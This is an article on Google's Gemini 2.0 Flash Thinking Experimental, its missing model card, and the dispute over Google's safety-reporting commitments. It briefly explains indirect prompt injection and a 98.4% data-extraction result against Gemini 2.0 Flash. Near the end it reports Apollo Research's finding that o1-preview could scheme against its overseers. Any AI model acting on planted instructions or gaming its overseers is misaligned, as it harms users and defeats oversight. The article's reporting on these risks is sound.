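# Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental and Its Missing Model Card

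## The model and what Google published about it

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental (Flash Thinking for short) is a large language model that Google released on 19 December 2024 and updated on 21 January 2025. It was Google's first reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Google offered it as an experiment, first to developers and then, from early February 2025, to anyone with the Gemini app. Google described the model on developer pages, in blog posts and on social media, but lists no model card for it. A model card is a short public document in which a developer describes how it built a model, the model's purpose and limitations, and its test results, including those from safety tests. The missing card became controversial because Google had made voluntary promises on AI safety, at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024,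 and critics read those promises as covering such documents. Most of the public argument concerned two related models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

An ordinary language model starts answering immediately, however hard the question is. A reasoning model first writes out its working, in which it may try an approach, find an error and start again. Longer working takes more computation and tends to give better results in mathematics, science and programming. Prompting a model to work step by step, known as chain of thought, goes back to a 2022 paper by Google researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model* (2024). Training models to work this way is newer. Google's Gemini Team explained in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the next generation of models, that it uses reinforcement learning (training by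 reward) to teach a model to use extra computation on a question, up to tens of thousands of passes through the network before the reply begins.

OpenAI publicly released a reasoning model before Google did. Its o1 preview came out in September 2024, as Silicon Republic's *Google unveils new AI model with ‘stronger reasoning capabilities’* (2024) noted, and passed a qualifying exam for the US Math Olympiad. Google reportedly had more than 200 people working on a response. By the time Google released Flash Thinking, the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek had also shown reasoning models. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024), took Google's entry as confirmation that reasoning models were the next big research area for the large labs. Flash Thinking displayed its reasoning, which o1 had hidden. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0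 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, called this an audit trail that might help people understand such models and perhaps make them safer.

### From release to shutdown

Google released the December version in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, and through the Gemini API, which lets developers' own programs call a model. Google logged the launch in the API's release notes as a "public preview". It came eight days after the first experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, on which Flash Thinking builds. The technology site Maginative reported an input limit of 32,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). The model accepted text and images but produced only text, and it lacked the search and code-execution tools of other Gemini models. Kowatek's *Google unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to rival OpenAI o1* put the input limit at 50 to 60 pages and the longest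 possible reply at 8,000 tokens. Users could read the reasoning in a "Thoughts" panel in AI Studio, and programs received it as the first part of each response.

Google replaced this version after 33 days. The January update accepted up to a million tokens, could run code and wrote longer answers (Li, 2025, *Updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model now available*). Google also advertised a "reduced likelihood of thought-answer contradictions", meaning fewer cases where the written reasoning and the final answer disagree. The December version therefore had this fault often enough for Google to advertise the reduction. People who hoped to use the visible reasoning to check the model would have benefited from knowing this in December.

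Programs also lost access to the reasoning. In *Has the API changed in gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp-01-21*, a developer on Google's forum asked why responses now had one part when the earlier version had returned two. By March 2025, Google stated on its developer page about thinking that the API did not return thoughts and that developers could see them only in AI Studio. Outside researchers could therefore no longer use a script to collect the reasoning from thousands of responses.

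On 5 February 2025 Google released the model to the general public, announcing in *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* that app users could try Flash Thinking for free. It also added a second version that could interact with YouTube, Search and Google Maps. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Gemini Thinks Faster* describes the app release as a benefit for paying users, but Google's post and 9to5Google's *Gemini app adding 2.0 Pro and 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental* both contradict that. Paying users got priority access to a different model, Gemini 2.0 Pro.

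Flash Thinking never lost its experimental label. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from experiment to general availability, Google's term for a supported product, in eight weeks. Flash Thinking was still an experiment on 4 November 2025, when Google announced that it would shut down the model's three API codes, all of which contained "exp", on 2 December. Google's release notes include follow-up entries confirming the shutdown of several other models, but none for Flash Thinking, and they do not cover the Gemini app. If the shutdown happened on schedule, the model was available in the API for just under a year.

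On its list of experimental models, Google told developers that such models were "not for production use", that it might swap one for another without notice, and that it did not guarantee any of them would become stable. It said it released them to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly and show its pace of innovation. According to the same page, they were available to all users of the API. Google did not consistently distinguish "experimental" from "preview". AI Studio marked experimental models "Preview" in its menu, and the release notes listed the January version as the "latest preview version". An argument that depends on which of the two words applied to Flash Thinking is therefore weak.

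### What a model card is

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in early 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a page or two of documentation, much as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. They worried that people would use a model in settings its makers had never tested, or on groups of people for whom it worked badly, and have no way to find out.

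The paper proposes nine headings for a model card. Model details cover who built the model, when, which version it is and what type. Intended use covers the purposes the developer had in mind and those it advises against. Factors are the groups and conditions across which performance may vary, such as skin tone or lighting for a face classifier. Metrics are the measures chosen and the reasons for them. The next three headings are evaluation data, training data and quantitative results. The paper recommends breaking the results down by factor instead of averaging them into one score. The last two headings are ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that scores comments for toxicity.

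Those were narrow classifiers, and developers of general-purpose language models have since adapted the format, giving less space to breakdowns by demographic group and more to safety testing. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, defines them more loosely: "Simple, structured overviews of how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated." Google's cards do include safety figures, and *Gemini 2.5* warns readers in a note to one of its safety tables against comparing the new numbers with those in earlier technical reports "or model cards". OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar but usually longer documents called system cards.

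### What Google published instead

The fullest description of Flash Thinking was the developer page on thinking. In the December text, which Willison quoted on launch day, Google said it had trained the model to generate its "thinking process" as part of the response, and that this made it reason better than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash. The March 2025 version keeps that explanation and adds sample code and two limitations. These are the restriction on where thoughts appear and the lack of both JSON mode (output in a fixed format that programs can parse) and answers grounded in Google Search. Both limitations are missing features. A model card would normally also cover the ways in which a model goes wrong, but Google published nothing on that or on safety. The page also gave no further detail on how Google had trained the model.

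Google's list of experimental models gave Flash Thinking one row, with a release date and a highlight that read "Reasoning for complex problems, features new thinking capabilities". A general warning against production use applied to every model on the list. Google did use the same page to give safety information about another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. It told developers that every image the model generated carried a watermark and that they were not allowed to generate images of people. The release notes for Flash Thinking added only dates, version codes and a sentence or two on the visible reasoning.

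TechCrunch's *Google releases its own ‘reasoning’ AI model* (2024) refers to a "model card" in its opening lines. The reporter more likely meant the short description beside the model's name in AI Studio than a formal card that Google published and later lost. Kowatek places this description in a side panel, where Google recommended the model for "multimodal understanding, reasoning" and similar tasks. It is a product blurb and, apart from being short, has nothing in common with the model card format of Mitchell and her co-authors.

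Google executives added some details on X. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote at launch that the company had trained the model "to use thoughts to strengthen its reasoning" and saw promising results when it allowed more computation. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called it "Our most thoughtful model yet". In January Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, praised the speed of progress since December, and Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's developer products, posted a list of new features that TestingCatalog reproduced. None of them mentioned a safety test in these posts, as the technology press quoted them.

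Performance figures took a month to arrive. The Ukrainian site ITC.ua complained in December that Google had shown no tests of its own to back its claims. In January the company published charts comparing its two versions, and the scores that *Gemini Thinks Faster* reports show how much had changed:

| Test | December version | January version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics for US school pupils) | 35.5% | 73.3% |
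| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 58.6% | 74.2% |
| MMMU (questions that combine text and images) | 70.7% | 75.4% |

The score doubled in 33 days, which is a good reason to treat the January release as a new model for testing, whatever its name. The numbers also show that Google was running structured evaluations on Flash Thinking and was willing to publish results, which were about capability, while the model was still an experiment.

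Two of the three blog posts in February contain nothing on safety. One is the app announcement, where Google described Flash Thinking as "currently ranked as the world's best model". The other, *Gemini 2.0* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), is for developers and has only one sentence on Flash Thinking. The third post, which opened Gemini 2.0 Flash to general use, ends with a passage on responsibility and safety (Google, 2025). Google wrote there that it had built the "Gemini 2.0 lineup" with a form of reinforcement learning in which Gemini criticises its own responses, and that this had made the model better at handling sensitive prompts. It was also using automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weak points, to look for risks including indirect prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve,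 such as a web page or an email.

"Lineup" probably includes Flash Thinking, since the same post announces the model's arrival in the app. The post describes the kind of work Google did but gives no results for any model. Flash Thinking is also missing from the post's benchmark table, which compares five other Gemini models.

Set against the usual contents of a card, the public material looked like this by the end of February 2025:

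| Usual content of a card | What a reader could find on Flash Thinking |
|---|---|
| Developer, date, version, type of model | Yes, apart from the model's size |
| Intended uses | In outline: complex problems in mathematics, science and programming |
| Uses to avoid | Only the general rule against production use |
| Training data | Nothing |
| Training method | One sentence: trained to generate its thinking |
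| Capability results | None in December; benchmark scores in January |
| Known limits | Missing features, and a remark that contradictions between thoughts and answers had become rarer |
| Results of safety tests | None; a general passage on the Gemini 2.0 models |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (tests for serious help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks) | Nothing |

Readers could find most of what belongs in the top half of a model card by visiting about six pages, but nothing from the bottom half was public.

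### The index of model cards

Google DeepMind's model card index is the best evidence that no card followed later. On 23 November 2026, the index had 28 entries under Gemini, going back to Gemini 1.0. They include Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose cards were last updated in April 2025, but not Flash Thinking. In a footnote, Google says it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", which seems to be why that model has no card either. Flash Thinking was also released only as an experimental model, but the index has no footnote about it.

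Google DeepMind notes that it used to keep its model cards at a different address. It seems unlikely that a card for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental was lost in the move, since the cards for much older models survived, as did those for minor ones such as RecurrentGemma.

The index and the release notes together also show that Google's practice changed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro to developers as a preview on 18 November 2025, and its model card bears the same date. The cards for the previews of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro also match their release dates. Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest example because it had a card from the first day but never reached general availability in the API. Google withdrew it from the API in March 2026 with "preview" still in its model code.

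### The technical report of 2025

Google also publishes a longer technical report for each family of models. The report that covers the 2.0 generation, *Gemini 2.5* (mid-2025), contains no safety results for Flash Thinking. Its safety tables have entries for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The report mentions Flash Thinking twice, first as the "original experimental thinking model" from which the Gemini Team's training recipe evolved, and again as one of a small number of experimental models that the team tried out with users while developing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither passage discusses safety.

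Results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are weak evidence about Flash Thinking, because the extra training that teaches a model to reason can make its responses to harmful requests better or worse. One table lists thinking as an experimental or preview feature of 2.0 Flash, which suggests that Flash Thinking might be a mode of that model. But the Gemini Team elsewhere describes 2.0 Flash as its "non-thinking model", and the version it lists for its capability tests is the ordinary one from February 2025.

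Two findings on other models show what a separate test of Flash Thinking might have found. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash broke Google's content policies slightly more often when their thinking was visible, and visible thinking was Flash Thinking's main attraction. In a prompt injection test on a simulated email assistant, the most effective of three attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted private information in 98.4% of cases, a worse result than for the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. The app version of Flash Thinking that worked with YouTube and Search also took in material written by strangers, so prompt injection was a risk there too. The 98.4% figure does not apply to that version, which had different tools and a different job, and Google published nothing on how vulnerable it was.

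The report is more definite about external testing. Google had invited independent groups to examine only Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, and the Gemini Team wrote that it had "not carried out external safety testing on the Flash models". That statement doesn't name Flash Thinking but almost certainly covers it, since the model was built on 2.0 Flash and carried the Flash name. Gemini 2.0 Pro was also experimental and had no model card, so an experimental label evidently did not rule out external testing.

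Google may well have tested Flash Thinking internally. In its report on the 2.5 models, the Gemini Team writes that it ran its standard pre-release safety checks on them "in line with the previous Gemini 2.0 releases", which suggests that the 2.0 models went through something similar. The closest thing to a published result on Flash Thinking's dangerous capabilities is a remark in the report's section on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that no current Gemini model could consistently get a user past the main bottlenecks. This arguably includes Flash Thinking, which was still available at the time. But the report appeared about half a year after Flash Thinking's first release and gives no score for it that an outsider could check.

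## Google's case for waiting

In April 2025, Google explained why it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an experimental release, and that Google used such releases to gather feedback. According to Techsoma's report on the interview, she also said that Google was still working out the right way to release its models.

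Doshi was speaking about 2.5 Pro, but it is natural to infer that her reason also applied to Flash Thinking. Both models were labeled experimental, and Google had told developers that it released all its experimental models partly for feedback.

### Why an experiment might not need a card

Doshi's explanation was brief, but the argument behind it is sensible. An experimental model is still changing, so a description of it soon goes out of date. The January update changed Flash Thinking's input limit and test scores, so a card written in December would have been wrong about both.

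A card is also most useful to people deciding whether to build on a model, and Google had told developers not to use experimental models in production. On this view, the card should wait until the product is settled.

Early safety figures can mislead, too. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, reported that 2.5 Pro broke Google's safety policies less often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points for text and 4.2 points for images. When Google updated the card on 9 May, the improvement for the same version of the model was 7.0 points for text and only 0.8 for images. Google had improved its tests, and it warned readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier cards. This is some support for waiting, but Google dealt with the problem by updating the card, and it could have done the same for Flash Thinking.

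The last step in the argument is that Google tests its models before release whether or not it publishes the results. If it does, a missing card leaves the public uninformed but doesn't mean the model was unsafe or untested.

### What Google said about its testing

A Google DeepMind spokesperson made this point about 2.5 Pro in a statement to Fortune on 2 April 2025. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" and that model cards were "forthcoming". The statement did not include any test results.

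Google described the two kinds of evaluation in mid-April, in its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025). Google runs development evaluations during and after training to measure, for example, how often the model breaks content policies and whether its refusals have the right tone. The developers can use the results to improve the model. People outside the development team run the assurance evaluations. They share only general findings with the developers and withhold the test prompts, because a team that knew the prompts could tune the model to pass without making it safer. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the assurance results and decides whether to release the model.

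Google wrote in the same card that it ran baseline assurance evaluations "for all models". Taken literally, this includes Flash Thinking, and it is fairly good evidence that Google tested the model before releasing it. Google also reported that the Gemini 2.0 family broke content policies less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro with most kinds of input, but slightly more often when responding to images. It didn't list the models it included in the family. Flash Thinking accepted images, so its users had reason to ask whether the small regression applied to it.

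Google had a separate reason not to test every model for dangerous capabilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy from May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm. One is the ability to help a group with few resources cause mass casualties. Google sets alert thresholds well below these levels. If a model stays under a threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. It tests sooner only after an exceptional jump in capabilities. Flash Thinking may have come out between rounds, in which case Google would have had no separate results to publish.

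This reasoning depends on fairly steady progress, but training a model to reason can produce a jump in capability. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes an example, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because it differed so much from 2.5 Pro, and found that it had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which 2.5 Pro had not.

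Still, Google was probably right if it judged that Flash Thinking posed no such danger. The January version of Flash Thinking scored below 2.5 Pro on all three tests for which Google published results for both models (for example, 73.3% against 92.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test), and 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels. But outsiders could not make this comparison until Google published the results for 2.5 Pro in May 2025, and by then Flash Thinking had been available for more than four months.

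### The publishing scheme

Google's April 2025 model cards open with a plan for three types of document. Each model card would give essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. Google would also publish reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences", and the card for 2.5 Pro added that one was "coming soon". A detailed technical report would appear once per model family, and the one for 2.5 was to follow once the models were generally available. A spokesperson gave Fortune the same timetable for the technical report and denied that Google had broken its commitments.

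Waiting until a family of models is complete is reasonable for a long technical report, but less so for a model card, which is short and easy to revise. The first card for 2.5 Pro was seven pages long, and much of it was standard text that also appears in the card for 2.0 Flash.

The printed plan also contains no exception for experimental models. Google described the cards as providing essential information on "Gemini models", without qualification. The card for 2.0 Flash even covered image output, which was still experimental, and labelled it as such. However, Google published this plan about four months after releasing Flash Thinking, so it is poor evidence of what the company intended in December 2024.

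In the May version of the 2.5 Pro card, Google dropped the sentence about separate reports on dangerous capabilities and put the test results in the card itself, which grew to 17 pages. In those tests, the experimental version from March had reached the alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level but expected that later models might reach it in the foreseeable future, and it began testing more often.

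By then the experimental version had been public for more than six weeks. A model can therefore trigger one of Google's warnings while it is still an experiment, and in this case the public learned of it from the model card.

Google later went back to separate documents. It published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in the same month as the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Newer cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), no longer include the three-part plan in their opening text.

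### A model that stays experimental

Doshi's argument works best for a model that is on its way to becoming a product, because its card is only delayed. Flash Thinking never became a product, so by Doshi's reasoning Google never had to publish a card for it.

This is a serious weakness, because Google alone decides when a model stops being experimental. If experimental models don't need a card, a developer can avoid documenting a model for as long as it likes by continuing to call it experimental. There is no sign that Google kept Flash Thinking experimental for this reason. More likely, the 2.5 models overtook it and finishing it became pointless.

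Google could reply that what it learned from Flash Thinking went into the 2.5 models, which do have cards. Those cards help people who use the 2.5 models but do little for those who used Flash Thinking in the winter of 2024–25, before any of the cards existed. A time limit would fix most of the problem. For example, Google could let an experimental model go without a card for a month or two, then either publish one or withdraw the model.

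The experimental label also doesn't explain the late model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not experimental during the delay. Google made that model generally available on 5 February 2025 and published its card on 15 April, 69 days later. Google seems to have fallen behind on its documentation in general in early 2025, and Doshi's explanation covers only part of the backlog.

### From weeks late to the same day

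Google's practice changed considerably over the next year and a half. The table compares the date each model became available to the public with the date of its card. For Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, the card date comes from Google DeepMind's index, which lists when Google last updated each card.

| Model | Label at release | Public release | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental | 19 December 2024 | None listed | – |
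| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Generally available | 5 February 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 69 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | None in its name | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Preview | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None in its name | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | None |

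The entry for 2.5 Pro is the most damaging to the argument for waiting. Google called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the April card, but ran the performance tests on the experimental version from March. In a footnote to the May update, Google confirmed that the model it had called the preview was "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". So Google published a card for that experimental model in the same month that Doshi gave the experimental label as the reason for having no card.

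The May update also shows how a developer can keep a card current while the model is still changing. Google listed the March and May versions side by side, with separate results for each. For the May version, it limited the new assurance evaluations to child safety. It also reran some of the cybersecurity tests, because the March version had reached the alert threshold in that area, and relied on the March results for the other dangerous-capability tests. Google could have handled the two versions of Flash Thinking in much the same way, with a short card in December and an update in January.

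Google released Gemini 4 Argon more gradually than Flash Thinking, which every user of its API could access on the first day. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that cybersecurity defenders got access first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use it. The model card has the same date, as does *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on the model's safety. A developer that wants early feedback can start with a limited group and have the documents ready by the time the public gets access.

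Google released two more models in November 2026, which Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The index may not have been updated since then, so these models aren't evidence for or against the pattern.

Google has changed its practice but has not formally withdrawn the exemption. None of the models in the table after 2.5 Pro was labelled "experimental", so Google could still apply the exemption to a future model that was. The index, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls a "comprehensive list of model cards", also retains its footnote on Gemini 2.0 Pro's experimental status. The footnote seems to apply Doshi's position to a different model. But Google would now find that position harder to defend, since Gemini 3 Pro was also unfinished at release and had a card on the first day.

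## The critics' case that promises were broken

In its defence, Google assumed that a company may decide for itself when a model is ready for a card. Critics replied that Google had already promised governments it would report on its models.

### What Google promised to report

The sixth of the eight White House commitments deals with public reporting. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies agree to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include four things:

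- the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it can responsibly disclose them
- significant limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find out whether it is fit for release

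"Within scope" limits the sixth commitment to sufficiently powerful models. For those models, it is the easiest of the eight commitments for an outsider to check, because it is a promise to publish. Private testing, however thorough, cannot fulfil it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that companies did not agree to publish evidence on the other seven, so a company could be keeping those without anyone outside knowing.

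The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the second set of promises to 21 May 2024. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy, the companies affirmed that they would follow current best practices. One of these is to report publicly on a model's capabilities, its limitations, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, and the dispute over Google turns on three of them:

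- **Paragraph I.** Companies will assess the risks of a model throughout its life, including before they deploy it. They should consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments.
- **Paragraph VII.** Companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or that is too commercially sensitive to justify the benefit to society, but should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments.
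- **Paragraph VIII.** Companies will explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help to assess the risks of their models.

Paragraph VIII requires very little. A company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. The exceptions in paragraph VII might justify withholding the details of a bioweapons test, but they seem unlikely to justify withholding the fact that a test took place.

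Nolan and Kahn also list Google among the companies that committed to the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which calls for similar public reporting. However, Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign the code in the way they signed some national commitments.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, a few days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shakeel Hashim wrote in his newsletter Transformer that the release broke promises Google had made to the US government. He called it "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". It described the model as state of the art on many benchmarks, which Hashim took as proof that the promises applied to it.

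Hashim was less concerned about the broken promise than about what the public couldn't know as a result. No law required Google to test the model, so publication was the only way to hold the company to good practice. Without a model card, he wrote, "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Google's new model was supposedly better than theirs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it was also more dangerous. Google DeepMind had not replied to Hashim's request for comment when he published.

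A few days later, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model, but the public had only the company's word for this. Outsiders still couldn't see what Google had tested for, how hard the testers had tried, or whether the results supported releasing the model.

Nolan and Kahn took the complaint to two outside experts. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that companies unable to meet their own basic commitments were "clearly releasing models too quickly". He wanted lawmakers to impose transparency rules if the lapses continued. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison goes further than the evidence, since Google may well have looked into safety first. But an aircraft maker must show a regulator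 its test results before selling a plane. In the United States in 2025, the closest equivalent for an AI model was a report the developer had volunteered to publish.

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson calling any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". The article records no argument from Google about how it read those commitments.

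Bankston called the new card "meager". It contained no results from attempts to trick the model into harmful responses, such as instructions for a bioweapon. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release and still had not, or had finished them but adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. The second explanation fits the facts poorly because, according to TIME, Google had already opened the model to its free users by early April. It could still be right if the policy depended on the model's label rather than on who had access.

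TIME dates the longer, 17-page card with the dangerous-capability results to 28 April, 11 days before the 9 May update. The 12-day gap between the first card and the longer one could reflect either late testing or slow paperwork, so Bankston's suspicion remains unproven. The evidence that Google reported late is much stronger than the evidence that it tested late.

### The lawmakers' letter

The dispute resurfaced on 29 August 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The letter had 60 signatories according to press reports, and the group's page now lists 63. They came from the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and included the former defence secretary Des Browne. The letter concerned only Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments.

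The signatories argued that labeling a model experimental does not change a company's obligations. In their view, a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which government agencies and other outsiders had tested the model, and when.

In a background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I, by reporting late and not mentioning external tests at first. It alleges an explicit violation of paragraph VIII, because Google had not said whether governments were involved in testing, even when reporters asked. This is the critics' best specific charge, since Google could have answered it in one sentence.

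PauseAI overstated one part of the critics' case when it wrote that none of Google's later technical reports said whether governments had been involved. *Gemini 2.5* says that for models with new capabilities or much better performance, the Gemini Team brought in outside groups "including domain experts and a government body". It does not name the government body.

Whether that was enough depends on how one reads paragraph VIII. The companies agreed to explain how outsiders are involved in "the process" of assessing their models, which could mean describing it in general or for each release. The lawmakers asked for an account of each release, which would be more useful, but the text does not clearly require it.

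### When the UK institute received the model

Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When Fortune asked in April whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer.

It did answer after the letter. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Google's models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google also named three of the outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, received much the same statement. (Both articles date the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.)

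These answers supplied most of what paragraph VIII calls for, about five months after the release. But according to TIME, Google said it had shared 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to let the public use the experimental version.

It is less clear that this broke a promise. Paragraph I calls for risk assessment before deployment, but for external evaluations only "as appropriate". Its examples of evaluators include a company's home government, defined by where the company is headquartered. For Google that is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is in London. TIME does not report when the other three testers got access, so someone outside Google may have tested the model before release despite the institute's late start. Google appears to have complied with the letter of paragraph I,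 if its account of its internal tests is true, but to have been far too slow on paragraph VIII.

### Why the complaint extends to Flash Thinking

Searches of the web and research papers turned up no criticism that named the missing card for Flash Thinking. Launch coverage such as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1* discussed the model's visible reasoning and its performance. The timing may partly explain this, since Google released the model to developers in the week before Christmas. By the time the missing documents became news, critics had a better target in 2.5 Pro, which was newer and stronger.

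The critics' central point was that outsiders cannot judge tests they know nothing about. Extending it to Flash Thinking is an inference, but a mostly straightforward one. That situation lasted 22 days for 2.5 Pro, or about five weeks if one counts to the dangerous-capability results, and never ended for Flash Thinking.

Bankston also worried that Google's plan for one full report per model family meant it would stop reporting on fine-tuned versions. These are models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose, and they can behave very differently from the original. Flash Thinking, which Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, was close to being such a case, so his concern applies to it more directly than he may have intended.

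Google had published little about the safety of 2.0 Flash at the time, either. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations, uses 2.0 Flash as an example. Google's release post mentioned a review by its internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings, no detailed account of the red-teaming and no list of the benchmarks used. Thomas Woodside, an AI policy researcher, said in Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. If he was right, anyone assessing Flash Thinking at its launch had to rely on tests of a model from the previous generation.

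Google's record before this was fairly good. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using documents available by the end of 2024. Google came third with 77% and met six of the seven criteria for public reporting, failing only the one on publishing the results of adversarial tests. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and most of Google's points for reporting came from an earlier Gemini technical report.

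What Google had published on Flash Thinking by the end of February 2025 would meet at most four of the same seven criteria. It would fail on safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing, which make up most of what a report should include under the White House text.

The complaint is weaker for Flash Thinking in two ways. Hashim was alarmed that the best model in the world might have new and dangerous abilities. Flash Thinking was less capable, so less was at stake, and it is less certain that the promises covered it.

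### What OpenAI published with o1-preview

OpenAI had faced the same choice three months before Google. On 12 September 2024, it released o1-preview in ChatGPT and through its API, saying "This is a preview and we expect regular updates and improvements" (OpenAI, 2024). Like Flash Thinking, o1-preview was its developer's first public reasoning model and came out under a trial label. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated the same day, covers o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini.

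The card has results for harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), false statements and bias. OpenAI rated the overall risk "medium" because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it rated the risk from hacking as low. The card also includes findings from two outside organisations. Apollo Research concluded that o1-preview had the basic capabilities for simple scheming, in which a model games its overseers to reach a goal. METR tested how well the models worked on their own and could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. It had less than a week with o1-preview itself. OpenAI had also given the US and UK institutes early access to a research version.

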